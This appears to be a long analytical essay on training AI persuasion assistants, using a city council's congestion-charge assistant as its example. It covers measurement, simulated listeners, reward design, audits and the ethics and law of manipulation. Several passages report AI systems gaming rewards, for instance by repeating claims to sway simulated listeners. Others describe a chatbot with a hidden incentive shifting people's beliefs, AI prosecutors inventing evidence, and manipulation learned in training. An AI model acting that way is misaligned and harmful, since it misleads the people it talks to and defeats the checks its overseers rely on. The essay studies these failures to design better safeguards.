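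When the care worker asks what she should think, the assistant can ask what matters most to her and work out which option fits. If she cares most about people who have no other way to get to work, the best fit may be the charge with an exemption for early shifts, or no charge until the buses start earlier. The assistant would still influence her through the options it describes, but the choice between them would depend on her priorities.

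## Turning measurements of people into a training signal

Whichever target the council chooses, training needs thousands of conversations and a score for each one. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a small persuader made four attempts at each of 16 scenarios at every training step. That is 64 conversations per step, or about 11,600 over the full run of 182 steps. If each took 14 minutes, the median in the British debating experiments, people would have to spend about 2,700 hours talking to the system, and any test a week later would add to that. The conversations also couldn't all happen at once, because each step changes the persuader that the next participants meet.

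Liu and colleagues used a simulated listener, as nearly everyone does. Developers tend to use real people only for testing, and even a test needs many of them.

### How many people a test needs

Suppose the council wants to know which of two assistants does better on some measure. The number of people it needs for each assistant is

n = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)² / δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the measure and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The value of z₁ is 1.96 if the council accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference between two equally good assistants. The value of z₂ is 0.84 if it wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. With a standard deviation of 25 points and a difference of 2 points,

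n = 2 × 25² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 2² = 2,450.

Detecting a difference of 1 point instead of 2 takes four times as many people, or 9,800 per assistant. Comparing ten versions of the assistant at the original precision takes 24,500 people in total. The council needs fewer people if it adjusts for each person's starting belief. If starting and final beliefs have a correlation of 0.7, the adjustment cuts the number by about half, from 2,450 to 1,250 per assistant.

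A standard deviation of 25 is realistic. When Shen and colleagues gave a chatbot a hidden incentive, people's beliefs moved an average of 5.8 points in the direction the incentive favoured, compared with 1.4 points for an ordinary assistant. The standard deviation was about 22 in both groups. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who talked to the manipulative chatbot would have moved further that way only about 55% of the time. Training depends on telling which of two conversations was more effective, and a single person's score from each does that barely better than chance.

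### How well simulated listeners match people

Shen and colleagues also gave four language models the real conversations and each person's starting belief, and had them predict the final belief. Predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46, so the predictions accounted for only 15% to 21% of the variation in how far people moved. In their summary, the researchers write that models underestimate the size of the change, but the detailed results are mixed. People moved by 3.3 points on average. When the models had only the conversation, the predicted change was 2.0 points for GPT-4o, 3.2 for DeepSeek-V3.1, 5.5 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 6.1 for Llama 3.1 70B.

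Even these moderate correlations may overstate how good the models are. Someone who starts at 95 has little room to rise, and a model can predict that from the starting score alone. Training compares several attempts to persuade the same listener from the same starting point, so the starting score wouldn't help the model choose between them.

A simulated listener can also behave sensibly in ordinary conversations but absurdly in unusual ones. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, recorded people's beliefs after every message from a persuasive AI. About half of the people barely changed their beliefs, while the rest changed theirs a lot early on and then partly reverted. The researchers then built a listener with an explicit network of related beliefs, in which, for example, the belief that short videos shorten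 attention spans affects the belief that social media makes people stupid. One language model splits each message into separate claims, each claim shifts the beliefs it is relevant to, and a language model writes the reply.

They compared this listener with two ordinary language models playing a person, one of which had a description of the belief network in its instructions. One persuader only repeated that the claim was true, or that it was false. It moved both ordinary models further than GPT-5's arguments did. On whether governments should have the right to censor the internet, GPT-5 moved one of them by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, while repetition moved it by 0.89. Among six persuaders, the one that only repeated itself ranked first with one ordinary model, second with the other, and last with the belief-network listener.

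Moore and colleagues assume that people would not fall for this either, which is likely, but they didn't test it. Their other evidence for the belief network is weaker. A language model rated its conversations as human-like as real ones (81 and 80 out of 100, against about 64 for the ordinary models), but that is only one model's rating. The researchers also compared the simulators' final beliefs with those of real people who had started from similar views. The average errors were nearly identical, at 0.143 for the network and 0.145 for both ordinary models, so a council that ran only this comparison would not have detected a listener that gives in to repetition.

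### Simulators trained on human data

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, judged user simulators by the assistants trained with them. They trained one assistant with a language model told to act as a user, and another with a model trained on real users' messages to chatbots. Training raised the first assistant's score with its own simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But when 283 people compared replies on writing tasks, they preferred this assistant to the untrained one only 50.6% of the time, so the improvement did not carry over to people. They preferred the second assistant to the untrained one 58.1% of the time.

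Using a larger model to act as the user helped significantly only when that model was trained on real messages. Suh and colleagues suspect that stronger models write more fluently without becoming more like real users, who leave things out and phrase things confusingly. *MIMESIS* (2026) likewise found that agents trained with a purpose-built user simulator outperformed those trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, though the nine users in that test were also simulated.

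The closest evidence on a reward based on learning comes from *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which built simulators of 60 real learners. Each simulator was trained first on the pooled records of many people and then on one person's records. The chess simulators predicted a player's actual move 51.5% of the time, compared with 23.2% for GPT-5.4 given the player's history. After reading a tutor's guidance, the simulators found the correct move 90.7% of the time, compared with 71.9% for GPT-5.4. The 90.7% figure measures how teachable the simulators are, but not how closely they match the players, because the researchers had no record of how each player would have moved after the same guidance. A simulator that learned from every hint would score 100%, even though no real student learns from every hint.

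The researchers then trained a chess tutor in two ways. In each, a simulated student saw the tutor's guidance and chose a new move, and the reward depended on how much better the new move was than the student's original mistake. Eight competitive players rated the results.

| Tutor | Replies without a seriously misleading error | Quality of guidance (1–5) | Fit to the student (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
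| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| StudentSim as the student | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

Yang and colleagues credit the trained simulator for these gains, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. Only the StudentSim reward also included checks for factual errors about the board and for whether the tutor taught by asking questions. Raters scored how well the tutoring suited a student who likes being taught that way, so the largest gains were in the two qualities that these checks rewarded directly. The smaller gain in guidance quality is better evidence for the simulator, though no student took a test.

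### How a persuader finds the quirks

Suppose a simulated resident is persuaded whenever a message repeats its claim. If the assistant happens to say twice in one attempt that traffic will fall, that attempt gets the highest reward, and the assistant repeats the claim more often in later attempts. After enough rounds, it may do little except repeat the claim.

*LOGIGEN* (2026) shows this happening with agents that carry out tasks for a simulated user. An agent trained with a simulator that gave very predictable replies earned higher rewards, and sooner, than one trained with a simulator that gave more varied replies. This would normally look like better learning, but when a different model played the user, that agent's performance rose and then fell as training went on. Varying the simulator's replies reduced the problem. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) notes that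 simulated users also tend to agree with a model's mistakes, which is another weakness that training can exploit.

The same rise and fall occurs with reward models, which learn to predict people's preferences. In a 2023 study, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used one fixed model to stand in for people's true preferences and trained other reward models on its judgments. As they optimized a system harder against those reward models, its score from the fixed model rose at first and then fell.

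Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how this depends on the amount of data. If a reward model learns from *M* comparisons between pairs of replies, then in their simplified setting the true gain can be at most

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the spread in true quality among possible replies, *p* is the share of them that suit a given prompt, and *K* measures how far optimization has moved the system from its original behaviour. The smaller of the two terms in the brackets sets the limit, so once *K* passes the logarithm, further optimization can't raise the limit and may make the system worse.

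More data raises the limit very slowly. If every reply suits the prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about 37%. In experiments over that range, the best true score grew roughly this slowly. A large reward model again stood in for people, and the researchers mostly picked or reweighted existing replies instead of retraining the system, so the exact curve may not apply to a persuader talking with residents.

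The practical advice is to stop early. Picking the best of 12 draft replies, as one version of the British experiments did, gives a *K* of only about 1.6 per reply, while long reinforcement learning can push *K* much higher. The council could also collect new conversations with people and retrain the simulator on them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that updating reward models this way slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before.

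### Sums, penalties and gates

A developer who doesn't trust any single target can combine several. Suppose the assistant is choosing between three messages to the care worker. The council scores each message on its gain in belief accuracy and on approval, which here means the predicted share of residents who would find the message acceptable after full disclosure. The council counts an approval score below 0.6 as a failure.

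| Message | Accuracy gain | Approval | Weighted sum | Penalty | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the other cities' results, good and bad | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gives the same results and shames her for doubting them | 0.90 | 0.30 | **0.72** | **0.60** | 0 |
| Thanks her warmly and tells her almost nothing | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The weighted sum is 0.7 × accuracy + 0.3 × approval. If a message fails on approval, the penalty subtracts 0.3 from the accuracy gain, and the gate cancels the reward. The second message passes on accuracy because shame stops her from arguing with the figures, but it fails on approval. It still wins under the weighted sum and the penalty.

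A weighted sum lets a high score on one target make up for a low score on another. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which the least acceptable of three outputs gets a reward of 0.64 and the best gets 0.62. If the bad output is rare to begin with, it stays rare under light training but dominates under harder training, so a small early test might miss it.

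The weights are also hard to choose. Liu and colleagues rewarded their persuader for the outcome of a conversation plus λ times the change in the simulated listener's beliefs. They measured those beliefs with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the listener felt more open to the proposal. On 120 new scenarios, the best version at each setting won full acceptance 35.8% of the time with λ at 0, 52.5% with λ at 0.5 and 30.0% with λ at 1. λ = 1 had looked best during training, but later in that run, acceptance on the new scenarios fell from 25.0% to 17.5% even as it rose in training. Asking about the listener's worries did more to raise the belief score, but spelling out who would do what, and when, did more to win acceptance.

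A penalty is as hard to set here as it was for the tutor that gave away answers. Given the numbers in the table, it would have to exceed 0.4 and grow as the assistant got better at shaming people. The Old Bailey researchers' deduction of 0.3 for each forbidden tactic has the same limitation.

A gate avoids this problem but depends on catching the failure. If the check misses the shaming, the second message earns the full 0.90. The check must catch the shaming more than 44% of the time for the honest message, at 0.50, to earn more on average. Giving a failed message −1 instead of 0 lowers that threshold to 21%.

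A message that fails a check also has to score lower than any message that passes. *StudentSim* multiplied the improvement in the student's move by two numbers between 0 and 1, one for teaching style and one for accuracy about the board. If the student's move gets worse by 0.8, an accurate explanation scores −0.8, but one with errors might have that multiplied by 0.2 and get a higher score of −0.16. The tutoring reward with two gates described earlier has a similar gap, because the penalty for failing a gate is 0.2 even when the student has lost more than that.

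Gates can also stall training. If every attempt at a conversation fails the gate, all of them get the same score, and the model can't learn which was better. In Liu and colleagues' version with λ at 0, all four attempts had equal rewards in 21% of groups. The council could start with a penalty, so that a mild failure scores better than a severe one, and switch to a gate once most messages pass. Approval and honesty suit gates, because no gain in accuracy should justify shaming someone. Accuracy and understanding make better main rewards, because more of either is nearly always an improvement.

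### An audit before deployment

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, advises testing a finished system on human judgments that played no part in training, because a high score from a reward model isn't enough. For the council's assistant, the audit could go like this:

1. Keep at least one target out of training. If the assistant trained on accuracy and understanding, test whether people still respond to sound objections and whether they approve after full disclosure. The developer must not use these results to choose between versions either, since that would make them part of the training.
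2. Try the assistant on unfamiliar simulators, with different models as judges. In Suh and colleagues' study, the assistant that did badly with people also did badly with simulators it had never met, so this cheap check can rule out some versions early.
3. Test the remaining version on real people and new topics, such as parking permits or a library closure. Someone outside the project should choose the topics and write the tests.
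4. Randomly assign people to the trained assistant, to one that only informs, or to a chat about gardening. The informing assistant should use the same underlying model and have the same facts and the same time, with instructions to answer questions without trying to change anyone's mind.
5. Before seeing any results, publish the result that would stop deployment, and let someone outside the project enforce it.

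The comparison in step 4 is the most likely to embarrass the developer, because in the conspiracy theory experiment described earlier, an AI that gave facts without trying to persuade was still effective. If the trained assistant does no better than one that only gives facts, the council has taken on the risks of optimized persuasion without any added benefit.

The council should deploy the trained assistant only if the test rules out that it leaves residents' beliefs at least 2 points less accurate than the informing assistant does. Stopping only if it does significantly worse would be a poor rule, because a small test rarely finds anything significant. With 2,450 people in each group and a standard deviation of 25, the margin of error is about 1.4 points either way. If the trained assistant came out 0.8 points worse, the true difference could be anywhere from 2.2 points worse to 0.6 better,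 so the council would have to stop. The council needs a similar limit for approval. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in approval from 80% to 75%, it needs about 1,090 people in each group who hear the disclosure and answer.

Averages can hide rare but serious failures, so the rule should cover those failures too. If reviewers read 2,450 conversations and find no threats or invented evidence, the true rate could still be about 0.12%. In a city where 100,000 residents use the assistant, that rate would affect roughly 120 people.

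A developer whose assistant fails will want to adjust it and try again. If a bad version has a 10% chance of passing by luck, ten bad versions have a 65% chance of at least one pass. The council should therefore recruit new people and choose new topics for each attempt, and publish the number of attempts.

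## Judging whether a better target makes optimized persuasion legitimate

Suppose the council's assistant passes its audit. Residents who use it have more accurate beliefs about the charge, understand how it would work, and mostly approve of how it talked to them. A critic could still say that the council had no right to train a machine on what changes people's minds. Whether a better target resolves this objection depends on what the critic thinks is wrong, and philosophers of manipulation have suggested at least five possibilities.

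### Five versions of the process-based objection

In *(Online) manipulation* (2021), the philosopher Michael Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence. A manipulator picks a method of getting someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether the method reveals any reasons that person has for doing so. Parents may know and care that their son has good reasons to eat vegetables, but by this definition they still manipulate him if they choose their method only because it gets him to eat them. *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), also by Klenk, discusses Moti Gorin's example of a politician who gives voters rational arguments only because she expects arguments to win the election. Klenk is inclined to call her manipulative too.

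Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* that the problem is hidden influence. They define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. These weaknesses include biases that people generally share and personal ones, such as a particular fear or a worry about money. People can allow for an influence they can see, whereas "when we learn we have been manipulated we feel played".

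Klenk replies that some manipulation is completely open. In one example, which he takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She can see what he is doing, but she feels guilty and cancels the trip. Klenk also points out that if manipulation had to be hidden, a victim could end it by noticing it, which would make it too easy to blame those who don't notice.

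Robert Noggle defines manipulation by the state of mind the manipulator is trying to produce. In his 1996 definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, manipulation is the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention can also fall short, when someone dwells on something that matters little to the choice.

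Other philosophers say that manipulation bypasses rational agency. Taken literally, this covers subliminal advertising but not the father's guilt trip, since his daughter thinks about what he says. If bypassing includes any non-rational influence, then dressing smartly for a job interview would count as manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that deception and a lack of transparency always circumvent rational decision-making, which would make hidden influence one kind of bypassing.

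The remaining complaint is that the council chose the target and no resident agreed to it. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation, when it is wrong, violates the terms of the relationship between the two people. A resident who opens a council's information page has presumably agreed to receive information, but she hasn't agreed to let the council steer her beliefs to raise a score she has never seen.

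### Influence by a machine that may intend nothing

Most of these definitions refer to what someone intends, aims at or attempts, and a language model may not intend anything. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues that chatbots have no communicative intentions. On the usual philosophical accounts, communicating requires aiming to express a proposition. A chatbot's reward model only scores particular texts in particular conversations, and the scores reflect the average preferences of paid raters, not the user's attitudes. If the paper is right, the assistant can't be trying to mislead the care worker.

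The developers' intentions don't always show whether a system is manipulative. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024) gives the example of automated A/B testing, in which software shows visitors two versions of a web page and keeps whichever gets better results. A designer who only wanted a good page may end up with an exploitative one. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) warns that AI systems can learn manipulative behaviour that their designers never intended. Wei and colleagues' prosecutors also invented evidence without being asked to.

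Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, avoids the problem by asking about function instead of intention. On this account, a video site's recommendations are manipulative if it chooses clips because they keep people watching, not because they reveal reasons to watch, whatever anyone at the company intended. This account suits a persuader trained by reward, whose developers know that it favours certain messages because similar ones scored well in training.

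Tarsney (2024) ignores the explanation and looks only at the effect. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, he calls an AI's statement deceptive if it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions (roughly, with the relevant information and a fair chance to think), and manipulative if it leads them away from the choices they would endorse under those conditions. He argues that AI should meet stricter standards than people do, but his test is more lenient than Klenk's on one important kind of case.

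### A frightening story that produces a true belief

Suppose the council rewards its assistant for belief accuracy, and one claim on the answer key is that serious road injuries fell in most cities that brought in a charge. The claim is true according to records, but the care worker gives it a probability of only 0.3. If the assistant takes her through the figures, she moves to 0.6 and the assistant gets a reward of 0.3. If it tells her about a six-year-old girl killed on a crossing in a city that had just voted against a charge, she moves to 0.8 and the reward is 0.5, so training will favour the story.

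The story and the belief it produces are both true. But one death can't show what happened across many cities, and the story would have persuaded her just as much if injuries had risen. The assistant's reward does depend on the records. If injuries had risen, the claim would have been false, and the assistant would have lost reward for telling the story. The assistant's choice of stories therefore depends on whether the claim is true, even though the story gives her no way to tell.

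The care worker doesn't know that the assistant tells such stories only in support of true claims. That makes it hard to defend the stories as a form of testimony, even though we often rightly believe reliable people without checking their evidence. If she did know, the assistant could just tell her that the records support the claim.

The five versions of the objection give different verdicts:

- By Klenk's definition the story is manipulative, because training favoured it for moving people and not for revealing reasons.
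- Susser and colleagues would probably agree if the assistant guessed that she had a young daughter and used the guess without telling her.
- By Noggle's standards her belief is fine, but her fear may be out of proportion and her attention fixed on a single death. Fear isn't always a fault, though. Graphic warnings about smoking don't seem manipulative, even to people who already know the facts.
- The story bypasses her rational agency only on the looser reading, since she heard it and thought about it.
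- On consent, she agreed to hear about the charge but not to have the assistant pick whatever would move her most.

By Tarsney's test the story isn't deceptive, since she would believe the same thing if she had studied the figures. The test seems incomplete, though. She is right, but the story that convinced her doesn't support her belief, so she can't tell when to give it up. If next year's figures show injuries rising, nothing in the story will prompt her to reconsider.

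### How the five targets compare

A broader test of accuracy would reduce the assistant's reward for telling the story. Suppose the council also tests the false claim that someone dies on the city centre's roads in most months. The care worker gives this claim a probability of 0.2. The figures don't change that, but the story raises it to 0.5. This reduces the assistant's total reward for the story by 0.3, to 0.2, while its reward for the figures stays at 0.3. The broader test works only when fear distorts some other belief that the council has thought to test.

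Rewarding calibration has much the same limits, and a persuader can also steer a perfectly calibrated listener, as the prosecutor steers the judge. Rewarding resistance to counterargument doesn't rule out the story either. Statistics may do little to dislodge a vivid memory, and a simple retention score would then favour the story over the figures. A test that compares her responses to sound and specious rebuttals would expose more of the problem, because the story doesn't help her tell them apart.

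The change is larger if the council rewards understanding, for example by asking her why injuries fell and what would happen if lorries were exempt. The story alone would score almost nothing, so training would favour explaining how fewer vehicles and fewer turns at junctions make crossings safer. The AI might still open with the story to hold her attention while she learns, as many teachers do. Her fear would then motivate her to learn the reasons instead of replacing them.

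To reward informed approval, the council would have to tell her that the assistant chose the story because similar ones had moved other parents more than figures had. If residents object, the assistant will be trained not to use the story. If they approve, hidden influence is less of a concern, although they learn about it only after it has worked. The assistant may also have produced their approval. Klenk raises a similar worry about definitions, arguing that if an AI convinced its users that covert influence was legitimate, designers shouldn't change their idea of manipulation to fit the users' new view.

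The table assumes that the council has built each test well.

| Target | Indifference to revealing reasons | Hidden influence | Faulty states of mind | Bypassed agency | No consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief accuracy | Remains | Remains | Answered for tested beliefs, not for emotions | Remains | Remains |
| Calibration | Remains | Remains | Answered for tested probabilities, not for emotions | Remains | Remains |
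| Understanding | Mostly answered | Partly answered | Partly answered | Mostly answered | Remains |
| Resistance to counterargument | Partly answered if the test separates sound from specious rebuttals | Remains | Partly answered on the same condition | Partly answered on the same condition | Remains |
| Informed approval | Remains | Answered afterwards | Partly answered, if people notice the fault | Partly answered | Partly answered, but too late |

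No target answers every version of the objection to optimized persuasion. Training for understanding best answers objections about how the influence works, and training for approval best answers objections about whether the person accepts it, so there is a case for using both.

### Selecting messages for their effect

Klenk's objection does not apply equally to all five targets, even though they all select messages by something measured in the listener. Suppose one hospital tests two leaflets about an operation and keeps the one that patients understand better, while another keeps the one that gets more patients to agree to the operation. Both select by a measured effect, but only the second is indifferent to reasons, because a leaflet can get patients to agree without giving them any reasons.

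This suggests the strongest reply to the process-based objection. A manipulator can ignore reasons because other methods also reach the goal. But if people can meet a target only by grasping the relevant reasons, a message can score well only by conveying them. Training then keeps the message because it conveys reasons, so the message isn't manipulative by the functional version of Klenk's definition. On this view, the right target makes a system responsive to reasons, whether or not it has intentions.

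In 2021 Klenk doubted that machines could aim to reveal reasons, because most couldn't grasp cause and effect. *Against Coercion* (2026) says that current language models arguably already show some reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to think and plan explicitly in terms of reasons. A model can have this capacity without always acting on the best reason. The paper also argues that a model couldn't get through demanding conversations without tracking what its users want. This makes it more plausible that a model could aim to reveal reasons, but a skilled con artist also tracks people's reasons, so the ability helps only if the training target rewards using it to inform people.

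To test the reply, it helps to separate why training favoured a message from how the message works on the listener.

| | It works by giving the listener reasons | It works in some other way |
|---|---|---|
| **Favoured because it reveals reasons** | An explanation that a patient follows | An explanation that a patient accepts because the doctor sounds confident |
| **Favoured because it moves people** | The politician's sound arguments | The story about the girl on the crossing |

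According to the reply, a good enough target makes moving people and revealing reasons the same thing, so the assistant's messages belong in the top row of this table. But even a message that training favoured for the right reason can work in the wrong way on a particular resident, like the confident doctor's explanation. The council can find this out only by testing the resident.

The reply also assumes that nobody can score well without grasping the reasons, and no real test guarantees that. Macina and colleagues' tutors, for example, could dictate answers for the student to repeat. Klenk suggests a way of judging such cases. In discussing the reminders sent by Headspace, a meditation app, he asks whether the designers would still have chosen the reminders if they hadn't revealed reasons to be mindful. In the case of a trained assistant, training would still have kept a message that raised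 the score without conveying reasons. A good teacher, by contrast, would refuse a pill that made pupils give the right answers without understanding them.

Some indifference therefore remains in training under any of these targets. How much it matters depends on how often a message can raise the score without giving reasons. That probably happens rarely with the first hospital's leaflet and often with a simulated listener that gives in to repetition.

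A designer can reduce the remaining indifference by judging messages before counting their effect. If a gate rejects every message that doesn't give a relevant reason, the messages that pass are selected partly because they give one. Klenk also proposes comparing a system's output with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons. The council can approximate this comparison with the informing assistant from its audit. If the trained assistant opens with the girl's death and the informing one opens with the injury figures, reviewers can ask whether opening with the death gives residents a better reason or is only more persuasive.

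The politician's case is harder, because her arguments work by giving voters reasons. If the arguments are sound and voters can follow them, voters have much of what they need to judge her policies. Their worry should be that she would turn to slander as soon as it worked better. An assistant that the council has stopped training won't switch to more effective tactics as they arise, so its record is a better guide than hers to future behavior. That stops being true if the council keeps training it on residents' reactions.

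Even if the assistant counts as manipulative by Klenk's definition, it isn't necessarily illegitimate. Klenk uses "manipulation" as a neutral term, suspects that manipulation is often permissible, and accepts that his definition covers a great many ordinary sales conversations. He also warns that the definition might make every generative AI system manipulative, which would leave no way to tell legitimate uses from illegitimate ones. The indifference objection is more useful for comparing targets than for rejecting all of them.

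### Consent and paternalism

Whichever target is used, the question of who was entitled to choose it remains open. Getting residents' approval afterwards isn't the same as asking their permission first, which the council could easily do. It could offer them a choice between an assistant trained to help people understand the charge and a plain one that only answers questions, and explain the difference in a sentence.

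Klenk leaves open whether consent can make manipulation permissible. He notes that some people may willingly adopt a health assistant that uses manipulative but effective tactics. But philosophers commonly think manipulation invalidates consent, so the trained assistant shouldn't write the notice that asks for consent. Individual consent also gives residents no say over the target. To give them one, the council would have to involve opponents of the charge in choosing the target as well as in writing the tests.

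Another objection is that optimized persuasion is paternalistic, even if every message is true and gives good reasons. In a 1991 article, the philosopher Alvin Goldman described epistemic paternalism, which means controlling what information people receive so that they form truer beliefs, instead of letting them judge that information for themselves. Courts do this when they keep a defendant's earlier convictions from jurors who might give them too much weight. Goldman thought such control was sometimes justified.

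A reward for calibration could teach the assistant to do the same. Suppose a charge cut traffic in five cities and traffic later came back in two, so 0.6 is a reasonable probability that a fall in traffic will last. Residents who hear about all five cities dwell on the two failures and put the probability at 0.4. Those who hear only about the three successes put it at 0.65. The squared error relative to 0.6 is 0.04 for the full account and 0.0025 for the partial one. The assistant gets a higher reward by hiding the failures, and doing so does bring residents' estimates closer to 0.6.

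Courts have safeguards that are missing here. Rules of evidence are public, lawyers for both sides can argue about whether to exclude something, and the judge is supposed to have no stake in the verdict. The council does have a stake, and residents can't challenge an omission they don't know about. The assistant should therefore describe all five cities and explain why traffic came back in two of them, even if this makes residents' forecasts slightly worse. The council could enforce this with a gate that rejects any account that leaves out known failures.

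Full disclosure doesn't remove every paternalistic element. In a 2014 article, the philosopher George Tsai argued that even rational persuasion can be paternalistic, because giving someone reasons can express distrust in her ability to find or weigh the evidence and can intrude on her own thinking. An assistant that corrects five of the care worker's beliefs before answering her question might do both, even if all five corrections are right.

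One reply is that she started the conversation, so if she asks whether traffic fell in other cities, she can hardly complain about hearing the answer. But that doesn't justify corrections she didn't ask for. Another reply is that paternalism means interfering with people for their own good, and a council has another reason to want an informed public, since each resident's opinion affects everyone else. That makes the corrections less paternalistic, though not less intrusive. A better solution is for the assistant to say that it has found a possible mistake and ask whether she wants to hear about it.

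The council is responsible if it trains the assistant to put first whichever fact moves people most, even though the assistant has to put some fact first. Defenders of nudges sometimes argue that because every presentation influences people somehow, nobody should object to choosing the influence deliberately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a man on a crowded train who can't avoid bumping into people, and who uses this to knock a rival for a job off the train as the doors close.

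### When good results outweigh the method

People who judge influence mainly by its results will be impatient with much of this. Suppose a river is about to flood a neighbourhood, and a true story about a family who stayed behind persuades twice as many people to leave as the official forecast. It would be hard to blame a council for using the story, or to admire one that withheld it out of respect for residents' reasoning.

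Hardly any philosophers defend the view that manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. A common view is that it is wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that there is always a moral reason against it, but stronger reasons can outweigh it. For example, manipulating a friend into not contacting an abusive former partner may be right overall, even though it would have been better to convince the friend honestly. Susser and colleagues also allow that a manipulative influence can be justified if it brings a greater benefit.

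The philosopher Sarah Buss doubts that manipulation does much damage to autonomy. She argues that it usually leaves people to make their own choices, and that it is a pervasive part of human life which is often harmless and even valuable, as in romance. Her argument counts against treating every optimized message as an attack on the care worker's autonomy, but it is less reassuring when one manipulator talks to everybody in a city.

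An outcome-based view also gives the strongest support to changing the training target. On this view, whether training on a given target leaves thousands of people right or wrong matters a great deal, and the method of persuasion matters less. Attitude change looks terrible by this standard, while accuracy and calibration look good.

But the congestion charge differs from the flood because the decision isn't urgent, residents reasonably disagree about it, and the council wants a particular answer. Results also include whether residents can later change their minds when the figures change, and whether they trust the council after learning what it did. If every public body used manipulative methods whenever it expected good results, many would do so for policies that turned out badly.

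The method may not even help much. In *Just the Facts*, the AI that gave facts without trying to persuade did not clearly do worse than the standard persuader. If a plain explanation works about as well, even a weak moral objection to the frightening story is enough to rule it out.

### Being right without being persuasive

Another proposal is to train AI to be good at reaching correct answers and bad at convincing people of wrong ones. *Risks from AI persuasion* treats the gap between persuading people and correctly explaining things as a special case of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers want. It recommends a norm of training models to be truthful and calibrated rather than to hold a specific set of values.

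Suppose a developer wants an AI to get better at moral philosophy and rewards it when philosophers approve of its arguments. This trains it to produce arguments that sound right to philosophers. The developer could mix in questions with provable answers and penalize the AI whenever people approve of its argument for a wrong answer. But the AI might learn to recognize which questions the developer can check, and avoid misleading arguments only on those. The penalty would then do little to prevent misleading arguments on moral questions, where an error might do the most damage.

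Where the right answer is known, a developer can at least measure how much more persuasive a model is when it argues for the truth. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, standard GPT-4o moved people only 1 point further when arguing against conspiracy theories, nearly all of them false, than when arguing for them. Instructing the model to be accurate increased the difference to 6.4 points, mainly because the model became much worse at promoting the theories.

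This difference still measures results, so a frightening story in support of a true claim would improve it. In a stricter version, the developer would train one system only to find correct answers, with no listener involved, and have it report them in a fixed, plain format. This would answer the objection that training selects messages for their power to change minds. But residents might not understand the reports, which would then do little good. People could edit the format for clarity, which would bring back some selection by effect, but of the kind the first hospital used for its leaflets.

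Even a careful norm of truthfulness can go wrong. *Risks from AI persuasion* warns that it would be hard to ensure truthfulness without locking in our existing biases and assumptions. An answer key written by the church in 1543, for example, would have locked in the church's.

### What the EU's ban looks at

The legal test is narrower than the philosophical one. The European Union's AI Act, whose ban on manipulative AI has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique has the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

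Under the rule, a complaint therefore has to succeed on both process and outcome. The frightening story would probably be lawful because it is true, it produces a true belief, and supporting a congestion charge is unlikely to cause anyone significant harm. The ban mostly doesn't cover manipulation that leaves its target no worse off, which is the main subject of the process-based objection.

The words "or the effect" let the rule cover a system whose developer never meant to distort anyone's behaviour. Under the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, the developer doesn't have to intend the harm either. "Purposefully manipulative" is harder to apply to a technique that a model picked up in training. Klenk's functional reading would help, since a technique can serve a purpose in a system even if nobody chose it.

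A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again only where significant harm results or is likely. This ban might apply if the assistant used a low-paid resident's money worries to push her into a costly decision, such as selling her car before the new buses were running. The Act would not normally apply to a British council serving its own residents.

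Neither ban mentions the training target. A developer could reward only attitude change and stay within the law, provided the system didn't use forbidden techniques in harmful ways. Records of what training rewarded would still be useful evidence in a dispute, because they can help show whether a manipulative technique was an isolated error or something the system had learned to do.
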